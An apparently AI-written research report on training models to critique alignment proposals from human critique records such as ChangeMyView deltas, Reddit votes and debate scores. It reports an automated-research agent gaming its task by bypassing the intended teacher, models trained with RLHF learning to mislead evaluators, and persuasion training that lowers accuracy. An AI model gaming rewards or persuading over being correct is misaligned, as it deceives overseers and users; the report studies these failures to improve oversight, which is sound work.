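# Can records of human adversarial critique train models to critique alignment proposals?

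## What a critic of alignment proposals would have to learn

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers or users intend. An alignment proposal is a plan, method or argument for achieving this, or for showing that a particular system will behave as intended. Researchers have published many proposals, and others have criticized them in papers, peer reviews and forum threads. Developers could train a language model on this large record of adversarial critique, but it is an open question whether the model would find the fatal flaw in a new proposal or only imitate how critics write.

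The question matters in practice because AI companies want AI systems to do alignment research, though that plan is disputed. The forum writer frmsaul calls it the companies' main alignment strategy in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026). Some of this research can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of a performance gap on one well-defined training problem, where two human researchers had closed 23%. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success.

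Many alignment proposals offer no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous system just to see whether it misbehaves, so someone has to judge the proposal first, from indirect evidence. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith) counts critiquing untestable approaches among the kinds of work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Models are still middling at this. In August 2026 the best one scored 73.6 on an index of such reasoning, whose ceiling *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) puts at around 91. Human criticism is the most plentiful example of the skill, and *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) lists extracting more signal from existing conceptual research among the ways to help.

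In this report, a critique is a text that argues against a specific claim, answer, paper or proposal. A critic is a model that writes critiques, and a judge is a person or model that rates them. A substantive flaw is a defect that, if real, defeats or seriously weakens a claim the text depends on. A surface objection is generic, peripheral or already answered, and leaves the main claim intact. A false objection reports a flaw that the text does not have. Style cues are features such as length, confidence or fluency that can sway a judge's rating but do not affect whether the critique is right.

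### Four critiques of one proposal

A real method makes the differences easier to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs of a model and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a number r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

A one-point lead for A thus predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The first model is then trained to produce outputs with a high r. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the method on video games and simulated robots (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into an assistant (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it the dominant technique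 for aligning language models.

Here is a bold version of the proposal, composed for illustration:

> Show people two answers from an assistant and ask which is better. Train a reward model on their choices, then train the assistant to earn high predicted ratings. Since people choose the better answer, the assistant will learn to answer correctly, even on questions its raters could not answer themselves.

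And here are four critiques of it.

> *Too little detail.* The proposal is interesting but underdeveloped. It ignores important edge cases, and without much more evidence it is hard to believe it would work in practice.

The raters will disagree with each other, so the reward model has to learn from inconsistent choices. When OpenAI applied the method, its raters agreed only about 73% of the time.

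> The method cannot work at scale because a person has to rate every answer the assistant gives during training, and training requires far more answers than any workforce could read.

> *Persuasion.* Raters choose the answer that looks better to them. On questions they cannot check, a wrong answer with a persuasive argument can beat a right one. Training then rewards persuasion, and the claim about hard questions fails.

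The complaint about detail would fit under almost any proposal ever written, and its author could have produced it without reading this one.

The point about disagreement is true. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and measured 72.6% agreement among them. But a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, and random disagreements tend to cancel out. Christiano and colleagues even built a 10% rate of random answers into their model of the rater. A defender can therefore grant the point and keep the proposal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) supports a deeper objection, which the critique as worded doesn't make. It reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in one dataset, which suggests that some ratings express no real preference at all.

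The objection about cost is false, though it would be fatal if it were true. The reward model exists so that people don't have to rate everything. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

That leaves persuasion, which attacks a claim the proposal depends on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the method's known problems into tractable ones and fundamental ones, which no improvement within the method can fully fix. It classes raters' careless mistakes as tractable, but the fact that raters can be misled as fundamental.

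Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) add experimental support in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people mark the results as right or wrong. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. The evaluators had only three minutes per question and ten per program, so the results count most directly against hurried rating. More time may not make the proposal work, though. Casper and colleagues cite a study of summaries in which evaluators without a time limit missed over half of the critical errors.

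The four critiques differ in whether they are right about the text and, if so, whether the main claim survives. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) keeps these questions apart in a seven-part rubric, with separate ratings for how central the attacked point is and how far the attack succeeds. A reader can't answer either question from a critique's tone. The critiques about cost and persuasion are similar in length and written with equal confidence, and a reader who doesn't know how the training loop uses human ratings has no good way to choose between them.

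The answers also depend on the exact wording of the proposal. Without its last clause, about questions the raters could not have answered, much of the persuasion critique would no longer apply. So a critic has to learn how a critique relates to a particular text, not just what good critiques look like in general.

### Three ways to train on a record

The record does contain critiques that address a proposal's central weakness. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post, makes much the same argument as the persuasion critique, that people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably, so a method built on human ratings probably won't scale. What a model learns from such a post depends on how developers use it.

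The simplest way to use the records is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model to imitate example texts. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each next word of a recorded critique more probable, given the proposal. This can teach the model the form of a critique, the known objections, and which objections are usually raised against which proposals. A model trained on many examples of the persuasion critique being raised against rating-based methods will probably raise it against the next such method, and will often be right.

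Imitation training does not account for whether an objection is true, however, so unless someone filters the examples, the cost objection gets the same weight as the persuasion objection. The record also leaves out most of the critic's work, such as the careful reading and the objections the critic checked and dropped. Carlsmith leaves open whether a model could learn to match a top researcher from that person's output without access to the thoughts behind it, and warns that a field as young as alignment offers few examples.

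A second use of the records is to train a reward model. Many records include votes, scores or replies, and the model can learn to predict these for new critiques, just as it does for answers in the proposal above. Developers can then have a critic write twenty critiques and keep the one with the highest predicted rating, or train the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings. Both methods make the critiques reflect readers' preferences, including ones that nobody could have written down as rules.

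A reward model trained on human ratings also learns the raters' errors. Wen and colleagues distinguish what developers truly want, what human raters approve and what the reward model predicts. For a critic, these become whether a critique identifies a real flaw, whether readers like it, and whether the reward model predicts that they will. Training optimizes only the last. If readers favour confident critiques, the reward model will score those critiques higher, and the critic will learn to sound confident. The persuasion critique therefore applies to the critic itself whenever its readers cannot check its claims. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found this pattern in assistants. Training on feedback raised evaluators' satisfaction but also increased empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

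Developers can instead use reinforcement learning to reward the critic for the outcome of its critiques. The model tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. The reward could depend on whether a critique leads to a corrected answer or identifies a planted error, a flaw inserted into a text on purpose so that critiques can be scored against a known answer. The record supplies a starting point and a collection of texts with known defects. The critic may become better than the people who wrote the record, because it can be rewarded for a good critique that no one has written before.

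A critic trained on outcomes learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the designers intended. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent was supposed to make a strong model learn from a weaker teacher. It found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry. For most alignment proposals, no outcome is available in time, so developers use a judge instead. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) covers a related task, training a model to plan the first experiment for an alignment proposal. The "expert critic" of those plans is another model, Claude Opus 4.5, working from a written prompt, so training does not penalize flaws that Claude overlooks.

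### What an approval label is worth

Most records include whether readers liked a critique but not whether it was sound. In an invented example, 20 of 100 critiques find a real flaw, and readers approve 80% of those (16) and 40% of the other 80 (32). Only 16 of the 48 approved critiques are sound, so a model that imitates only approved critiques would learn from a set that is two-thirds unsound.

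Before anyone votes, the odds that a critique is sound are 1 to 4. Approval doubles those odds to 1 to 2, because readers approve 80% of sound critiques and 40% of unsound ones. Stricter readers improve the label only if they raise the ratio between those two rates.

| Readers | Approve of sound | Approve of unsound | Total approved | Sound among approved | Sound but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
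| Original | 80% | 40% | 48 | 16 (33%) | 4 |
| Stricter with everything | 40% | 20% | 24 | 8 (33%) | 12 |
| Stricter mainly with unsound critiques | 60% | 10% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 |
| Original, facing a more persuasive critic | 80% | 65% | 68 | 16 (24%) | 4 |

If readers simply approve fewer critiques, the proportion of approved critiques that are sound stays the same, and they reject 12 of the 20 sound ones. Checking more carefully raises that proportion to 60%, but readers still reject 8 sound critiques, which may well include the hardest to follow. The last row applies a shift that Wen and colleagues measured on reading questions, where acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% after training. If a critic learned to persuade to the same degree, the proportion would be hardly better than the 20% expected from picking critiques at random.

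The damage that wrong labels do to a reward model depends less on how many there are than on whether they have something in common. If readers err independently on one sound and one unsound critique from the original case, and approve exactly one of the two, it is the sound one about 86% of the time. A reward model with enough data could learn to prefer sound critiques from such labels. But if the 32 unsound critiques won approval because they were confidently worded, more data would only train the reward model to reward confident wording more precisely.

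### How to test a critic

Three measurements can determine whether training worked, and they apply to every case in the following sections. Approval is not one of them because its reliability is in doubt.

One test of a critic is whether it finds known flaws. These can be planted, and Carlsmith suggests making subtly bad philosophical arguments for a similar purpose. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen, where later work has settled the answer. Planted errors are easier to score but limited to mistakes that somebody thought of inserting. Skill at finding a reversed sign or a missing step may be weak evidence that a critic can find a bad assumption the whole field shares.

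A critic that objects to every sentence will find every planted error, so a test also has to count how often the critic reports flaws that don't exist. This requires either texts known to be sound or experts who check each reported flaw. Texts known to be sound are easy to find in arithmetic but scarce in alignment, where an expert may wrongly believe a proposal is sound.

The remaining measurement is whether the result holds when a critique's style changes. An experimenter can rewrite a critique to be shorter, more hesitant or clumsier while keeping its argument, and ask the judge to rate it again. If the rating drops, the original score was partly for the prose. This check matters even when experts supply the ratings. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and the model-written ones disproportionately weak, so a judge could do well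 on their data just by recognising who wrote each critique.

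## ChangeMyView and other datasets of persuasive arguments

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain why they hold it and invite others to change their mind. A post must be at least 500 characters long, and its author has to answer challengers, normally within three hours. If a reply changes the author's view, the author responds with a delta (the character Δ) and an explanation of how the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and counts each user's deltas.

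On ChangeMyView, the person who made a claim awards a delta to the particular reply that changed their view, whereas many records of argument show only what bystanders thought. This makes the forum easy to turn into training data. Developers can label replies with a delta 1 and the rest 0, then train a reward model to predict the label or fine-tune a critic on only the replies with deltas. But deltas are rare. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) counts 11,643 among 1,017,724 comments, or about one in 87.

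One ChangeMyView poster argued that drivers should be free to choose any speed as long as they don't drive recklessly. A challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless, since speed is the usual standard, and how a court would settle who was at fault in a crash. Another described a road where one car does 35 miles an hour and the next wants to do 65, and argued that limits protect people by making other drivers predictable. Only the second reply won a delta, the forum's mark for a reply that changed someone's view. A model trained on this pair would learn to prefer the second reply, although the first attacks a condition the whole proposal depends on.

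### What separates winning replies from losing ones

The example comes from Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, who collected 20,626 discussions from the forum's first two and a half years. They wanted to know how the phrasing of an argument affects its success. For each challenger who won a delta, they looked for an unsuccessful challenger to the same post whose opening reply used the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity by

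J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of words in the two replies, without function words such as "the" and "of". J is the number of words the replies share, divided by the number that appear in either. This gave 3,456 pairs for training and 807 later pairs for testing. A model had to say which member of each pair had won, so guessing would be right half the time.

One strength of the design is that both replies answer the same person, so a difference between stubborn and open-minded posters can't explain why one reply won. But matching on vocabulary also removes much of the difference in content. Tan and colleagues did this on purpose and left strategies of reasoning for others to study. Their results therefore show how well style predicts success when two replies make roughly similar points, but not how much the points themselves matter.

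Length was a strong predictor of persuasion. Choosing the longer opening reply was right 60% of the time, and choosing the challenger who wrote more over the whole exchange was right 66% of the time. To control for length, the researchers cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

The best small group of features measured how many words a reply shared with the original post. A model using only these features picked the winner 65.1% of the time from opening replies, compared with 59.6% for a model that used the individual words of the replies. The word-overlap model did almost as well on the shortened versions. Winning replies repeated fewer of the poster's content words for their length and more of the poster's function words.

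In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, even among people using the forum for the first time. Within the matched pairs, however, order of arrival predicted which challenger won the delta only 54.3% of the time. Challengers who were still arguing with the poster after five rounds had almost no chance of winning one.

| Feature | Winning replies | With length made equal | Could it track substance? |
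|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer | Removed by design | Partly, since reasons take space, but so does padding |
| Content words shared with the post | Fewer, relative to length | Still fewer | Yes, if the new words bring a new consideration |
| Links | More | Still more | Yes, if the source supports the point |
| Hedges such as "it could be the case" | More | No longer significant | Slightly, if the hedge marks a real limit |
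| Emotional intensity of the words | Calmer | Still calmer | No |
| Bullet lists and italics | More | Not measured | No |
| Order of arrival | Earlier | Not applicable | No |

The overlap result is the most encouraging one for training a critic, because a challenger who brings up something the poster has not considered will need words that are not in the post. But a challenger who changes the subject will also use new words, and a count of shared words cannot distinguish the two. Links have the same weakness as a measure, because nobody checked whether the linked pages supported the arguments.

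### Which sentences people attack

A critic also has to choose which sentences to attack. Jo, Bang and colleagues (2020) studied this choice in *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments*, using ChangeMyView discussions from 2014 to 2019. Users often quote the sentence they object to, so the researchers could match many replies to specific sentences in the post. They labelled a sentence as attacked if a direct reply quoted it, or if one sentence of the reply repeated at least four of its content words. They counted the attack as successful if that reply, or the discussion beneath it, earned a delta.

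When labelling successful attacks, the researchers excluded replies with more than three quotations, because a delta could not show which quoted passage had been successfully challenged. They also read 500 comments to check whether people were quoting sentences merely to agree with them, and found only one that did. In the training data, challengers attacked 119,254 of 420,545 sentences (28%), but only 8,746 sentences counted as successfully attacked.

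Two of the researchers then read 156 attacks and sorted the reasons that challengers gave. Challengers most often said that the attacked sentence was true but did not support the main claim (19%). Others raised a case that suggests the opposite judgment (18%), pointed to exceptions (17%), or said that the sentence was false (12%). Less often, they complained of missing evidence or of a contradiction with another part of the post. Most of these objections are substantive, and a good critic of alignment proposals would use all of them. The percentages record what challengers alleged, and some allegations may have been wrong.

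Jo and colleagues next measured features of each sentence, such as its topic, its tone, and whether it made a prediction or cited a source. They also looked for similar statements on Kialo, a site where users build trees of arguments for and against a claim. The language technology of the time could not reliably detect irrelevance to the main claim, which was the most common reason for attack, or contradiction within the post. They left both out, so their features miss much of what makes an attack central.

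The features that attracted attacks often differed from those associated with successful attacks. Negative sentences had 34% higher odds of attack than other sentences, but attacks on them succeeded no more often. Sentences with citations had about half the usual odds of attack, but attacks on them had 17% higher odds of success. Definitions and expressions of confusion were also promising targets, though challengers did not favour them. The researchers suggest that posters tend to change their minds when someone undermines a fact they thought they had evidence for.

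In the prediction test, each model ranked the sentences in a post from most to least attackable. The table gives the share of posts whose top-ranked sentence had the right label, counting only posts that had at least one sentence with that label.

| Method | Top choice was attacked | Top choice was attacked successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 35.9% | 18.9% |
| Longest sentence first | 42.9% | 22.3% |
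| Model using the measured features | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | 49.6% | 28.3% |
| Three undergraduates | 51.7% | 27.8% |

BERT did as well as the students at finding sentences whose attackers won deltas, but the students were only about five points better than a rule that picks the longest sentence. Either the students were poor at spotting weak points or the label is a poor guide to where those points are, and the experiment doesn't show which. Choosing a sentence with a fatal flaw counts as a wrong answer if nobody quoted that sentence.

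BERT's input was also limited to the sentence it was scoring and did not include the main claim, so its score could not reflect whether the poster's argument depended on that sentence. It learned which kinds of sentence tend to be attacked successfully on this forum. A critic could use this to decide where to look first, but the same sentence can be an aside in one proposal and the central assumption of another.

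### Generating the attack

In *Argument Undermining*, Alshomary, Syed and colleagues (2021) gave their model the missing context, then had a second model write the objection. They treated a post's title as its main claim and each sentence of the body as a premise.

First, a version of BERT reads each premise together with the main claim and gives it a weakness score s. Training minimizes

L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log( exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ),

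where yᵢ is 1 if a challenger quoted premise i and 0 otherwise. The fraction turns the scores of one post into shares that add up to 1, so the model can reduce L only by scoring the quoted premises above the others in the same post. Its top choice was a quoted premise 50.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the earlier BERT model. Seeing the main claim and comparing premises thus helped, but by only two points.

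In the second step, an early GPT model with 110 million parameters receives the post, with the weak premise marked, and learns to write the reply. It trained on about 67,600 examples, each with an argument, a quoted premise and the challenger's response. It was trained both to predict the next word and to distinguish real responses from irrelevant sentences.

Alshomary and colleagues first tested the writing model on premises that people had quoted. Three annotators compared its replies with those of a similar model trained without marked premises. By majority vote, they judged the new model's reply more relevant in 28 of 50 cases and more appropriate as a counter-argument in 28 of 50. Chance alone would give a result at least that good about a quarter of the time. Automatic scores, which count words shared with the human reply, also slightly favoured the new model.

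The researchers then ran both steps together and compared the results with those of an older system by Hua and Wang. Three annotators rated 100 examples from 1 to 5, and gave the new system 2.65 for correctness against 1.81 for the older one. "Correctness" here meant that the reply was relevant and disagreed with the argument, not that the objection was right. The annotators agreed only modestly on this rating, and hardly at all on how rich the content was. One published output, about income inequality, is barely coherent, but the model that wrote it was tiny by today's standards, so this is weak evidence about what a current model could learn from the same examples.

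The labels are a more lasting problem, because this experiment counts a premise as weak if somebody quoted it, whether or not the reply won a delta. Jo and colleagues had already found that challengers tend to target negative sentences, even though these are no easier to refute. A model trained on quotations therefore learns to pick the sentences that challengers pick, including their poor choices.

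Careful annotation can remove some of the noise. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Argue with Me Tersely*, hired 24 annotators with debate experience to read ChangeMyView replies and pick out the sentences that countered the quoted statement. Two people assessed each example and a third settled disagreements. This produced 31,197 pairs of statements and counter-arguments.

Lin and colleagues also trained a judge to rank each chosen sentence above other sentences from the same reply, and to rank both above stock responses that would fit almost anywhere. They found that some models produced such stock responses and still earned acceptable scores on measures of word overlap, but the judge gave them low scores. This training directly guards against generic complaints, like the one about too little detail in the four critiques of human feedback. It offers less protection against the false objection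 about cost, which is specific and clearly opposes the proposal.

### Ratings from crowds, experts and debate judges

A delta reflects the opinion of one person who has a stake in the argument, whereas crowd ratings come from people without one. In 2016 Habernal and Gurevych built the dataset UKPConvArg1 by showing crowd workers pairs of arguments from web debates and asking which was more convincing. IBM's argument-quality data also allow comparisons between pairs of arguments for and against stated policies.

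A judge could reproduce many of these ratings without following the argument or checking its claims. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) uses word lists and simple rules to build 55 measures of features such as statistics, connectives, politeness and length. A basic statistical model using these measures agreed with the crowd on 77.5% of UKPConvArg1 pairs, and much of what the style measures contributed came from length. GPT-4o, with no training on the task, agreed on 85.5%, so the crowd was probably responding to more than surface features.

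On IBM's data, the same measures were right only 59% of the time. Words that signal explicit reasoning, such as "because" and "therefore", were among the best predictors on UKPConvArg1 but had no detectable effect on the IBM comparisons or on deltas. A reward model trained on one of these datasets would therefore learn preferences that do not carry over to the others.

A rating of "convincing" also combines several qualities of an argument. Wachsmuth and colleagues separated them in 2017 with a scheme that many later datasets use. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) summarizes the scheme's three main dimensions. Logical quality, or cogency, depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Rhetorical quality is effectiveness in persuading an audience, which depends on things like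 clarity, credibility and emotional appeal. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, depends on whether the argument helps to resolve the disagreement, which includes dealing with counter-arguments.

The scheme helps explain how a critique can be sound but of little use. The earlier objection that human raters disagree is cogent, but its dialectical quality is low because it does little to settle whether the proposal works. The false objection about cost might score well only on rhetorical quality. Training a critic for alignment proposals requires labels for logical and dialectical quality, which a single persuasiveness score doesn't provide.

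People find these dimensions hard to rate separately. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate 304 arguments on 15 dimensions, choosing them from a pool of seven partly because they had agreed with one another in a pilot. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would predict. Overall quality also correlated most strongly with the three main dimensions, so even experts who find an argument persuasive tend to find it logical too, and vice versa.

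Crowd workers have rated the same 304 arguments on all 15 dimensions. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that this study showed crowds can apply the scheme, but concluded that the task needed to be simplified before they could do it reliably. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) used simpler guidelines and found agreement between crowd and experts of at most 0.55. The experts agreed with one another about as well, so crowds are a reasonable substitute for them. But agreement this low limits how well a model could learn from such ratings to tell a cogent argument from an effective one.

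Comparing two arguments is easier than scoring one. For the Webis-ArgQuality-20 dataset, crowd workers made 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments, judging each dimension of quality separately. The standard formula for turning such comparisons into a ranking is also the one used in reward models. Ocampo and colleagues asked 12 language models to make the same comparisons, and the best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had an agreement of 0.493 with the crowd. But only one worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how well two workers would have agreed with each other.

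Competitive debates have better-trained judges. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains 256 speeches from 32 tournament debates, with the judges' score for each speech and ranking of the four teams. The judges follow a long manual, which says that the last speakers should identify the main points of conflict and explain why their side won them. Judging this way comes closer to rewarding central objections than a delta or a crowd vote does.

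The rules also limit what a model can learn from the scores. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and no internet access. Judges are supposed to think like informed citizens without special knowledge, and to discount technical concepts unless a speaker explains them. So a false technical objection can stand if the other team doesn't know the answer. Each score covers a whole seven-minute speech, so it doesn't measure the quality of any particular argument.

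The 2024 models that Tiwari and colleagues tested predicted the scores poorly. They came within five points for about 70% of speeches, but tournament scores vary little, with an average of 80.25 and a standard deviation of 2.69. A judge who gave every speech the average score would come within five points at least 71% of the time, and more than 90% of the time if the scores follow a bell curve. Newer models may well do better.

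### From a changed mind to a flaw

Training a critic on deltas assumes that a reply which changed someone's mind found something wrong with their argument. That is sometimes true, but Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, point out that a change of view can mean that the poster abandons the view, qualifies it, or keeps it while conceding a good point. A concession can reward an objection that leaves the main claim standing, yet it gets the same binary label as a reversal.

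We can learn even less about a reply from a missing delta. In about 70% of busy discussions, nobody wins one. Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019), in *Changing Views*, note that a persuaded reader may never say so, and that a poster who has run out of arguments may still hold on to the belief. The label also depends partly on the poster's openness to persuasion, which is hard to judge. Tan and colleagues tried to predict from the original post whether its author would change their mind, and their best model was barely better than chance. Human annotators were no better than chance at a paired version of the task. Matched pairs remove the influence of the poster's openness, but a reward model trained on replies pooled from many posts could learn to score the poster along with the critique.

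Recent studies suggest that tact earns deltas more reliably than refutation. Freeborn and colleagues had a language model sort replies by strategy and tested which strategies predicted a delta. Replies that conceded points or showed empathy were more likely to earn a delta. Replies that challenged assumptions and arguments were less likely to earn one, and those that used logical reasoning were slightly less likely. The category for challenges includes pointing out flaws, but also dismissing arguments and questioning authority, so the result may partly reflect rudeness. Even so, training a critic to earn deltas could teach it to soften or omit direct statements of flaws, which readers of alignment proposals most need.

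Storytelling also makes comments more persuasive. Nabhani and colleagues estimated how story-like each of 963,253 comments was and found that an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of a delta by 57%. They controlled for length and differences between users, so the effect is unlikely to come only from longer comments or more skilful writers. A story can provide evidence, such as a counterexample from someone's own life, but the ratings measured curiosity and suspense rather than whether the story was relevant or true.

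Current language models do not predict posters' decisions well. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies and asked eight models, one reply at a time, whether the reply would change the poster's view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best. Longer replies were more persuasive to both models and people, but confident wording helped only with people. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters.

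This could mean that the models misjudge what persuades people, or that the deltas depend on facts about the poster that no reader of the text could know, in which case even a perfect judge of arguments would do badly. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the models with human readers, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, agreement with deltas is a poor test of a critic. All eight models also became harder to persuade when asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster.

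There is still a good case for the forum. Successful challengers are 1.5 times as likely as unsuccessful ones to quote specific sentences, so targeted attacks seem to work better than general disagreement. The reasons Jo and colleagues found for those attacks, such as counterexamples and irrelevant premises, are the ones a careful reviewer would give. Unlike an outside judge, the poster also knows which reasons the belief really rests on, so when an attack on a particular reason earns a delta, that is some evidence that the reason was central.

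This supports using ChangeMyView to teach a critic where to look and what kinds of objection to try. It gives much less support to using deltas as a reward, because a reason can be central to someone's belief without being false. An alignment proposal also has to work whether or not its author is open to persuasion. Developers could ask experts whether the sentences that were successfully attacked were actually mistaken, which none of these experiments did. They could also use the explanations that posters write when they award a delta. If a poster writes "I had not thought of that exception", that is a far better label than the delta itself, while "you put it kindly" is a reason to leave the reply out of the training data.

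## Models trained for votes, approval and persuasion

Few Reddit comments win a delta, but almost all have a score that depends on readers' votes. Researchers have used such votes, shifts in political opinion, and people's judgments of whether an answer is correct as training targets for language models. None of these researchers set out to build a critic, but most also measured accuracy or truthfulness, so their results show how learning to please an audience can affect a model's accuracy or truthfulness.

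### Reddit votes as a reward

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used votes to teach models to sense when a joke, sympathy or bluntness is appropriate. The researchers collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 Reddit communities. Because vote totals depend on the size of the community, they counted a comment as successful if it scored at least 40% as many points as the comment above it. A reply to a 100-point comment, for example, needed at least 40 points.

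A Llama model with a billion parameters then learned to predict whether each comment succeeded, given the comment, the post, the comment above it and some competing replies. It was right about 71% of the time on new comments. Its predictions were the reward in reinforcement learning, which trained another language model to write replies with a high predicted chance of success. Scott and Roberts did this with six models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on Reddit conversations and another on ordinary chat data. Reddit could influence the second copy only through the reward.

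In one of their training examples, a post asks why people are so uncurious when they carry a library in their pockets. One reply says that curiosity has to compete with easier pleasures. Another, labelled a success, says, "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning." The second reply is snappier but makes the same point. A critic trained with this reward could do well by finding a popular objection and wording it better.

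Scott and Roberts also built a reward model that used a comment's community and posting time. It predicted votes better, ranking a successful comment above an unsuccessful one 77.2% of the time, up from 75.0%. But it was worse for training other models. Training with the original reward model had raised the humour score of Falcon 1B, a small language model, from 0.498 to 0.514 and cut its toxicity from 0.058 to 0.041. Training with the new one lowered humour to 0.491 and raised toxicity to 0.100. Results for a second small model were mixed, so the finding rests mostly on Falcon.

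The researchers think the reward model took a shortcut. The community and the hour of posting help predict votes regardless of what a comment says, so a model given this information can learn less about the text. A reward model for critiques on an alignment forum could have the same problem if it saw the critic's name or the date. It would then predict votes well but help little in choosing between two critiques of the same proposal.

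After training on ordinary chat data with the vote-based reward, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Falcon 7B's score, for example, fell from −21.6 to −35.1, where higher is better. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by a point at most, which suggests that the models had not simply forgotten facts. Scott and Roberts conclude that the votes themselves conflict with accuracy.

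That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the data. The researchers write in their summary that factuality fell in every condition, yet three of the six models became more truthful when trained directly on Reddit conversations. They also did not repeat the training with a reward unrelated to votes, so some of the loss in factuality may come from training against any weak reward model.

### Training for persuasion

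*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest persuasion experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to persuade them. A model's effect is the difference between the average final rating of the people who talked with it and that of a control group. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

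The researchers trained Llama models for persuasion in two ways. They fine-tuned the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. They also trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one to send.

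| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model picks Llama's replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Largest Llama model told to make up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

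Imitation made the models more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive, while the reward model made them more persuasive but less accurate. The reward model raised the smallest Llama model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Picking the best of 12 replies is a fairly weak way to optimize for a reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can optimize much more strongly.

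Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the main mechanism of persuasion is the amount of information in a conversation. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Moral appeals did worse than either. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also less accurate when it made more claims. When instructed to use facts, it made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The researchers think the errors are a by-product of making so many claims and do not themselves persuade people, because the Llama model that deliberately made things up was no more persuasive as a result.

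Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, also compared imitation with a reward, but used language models as the audience. They trained on ChangeMyView topics and asked a listener model to rate its agreement with a claim Q, and with the opposite claim, from 0 to 4. They combined the two ratings into

S = 0.5 + (s(Q) − s(not Q)) / 8,

which runs from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A reply that raised S earned the share of the remaining distance to 1 that it covered, so moving the listener from 0.25 to 0.5 earned a third of the maximum.

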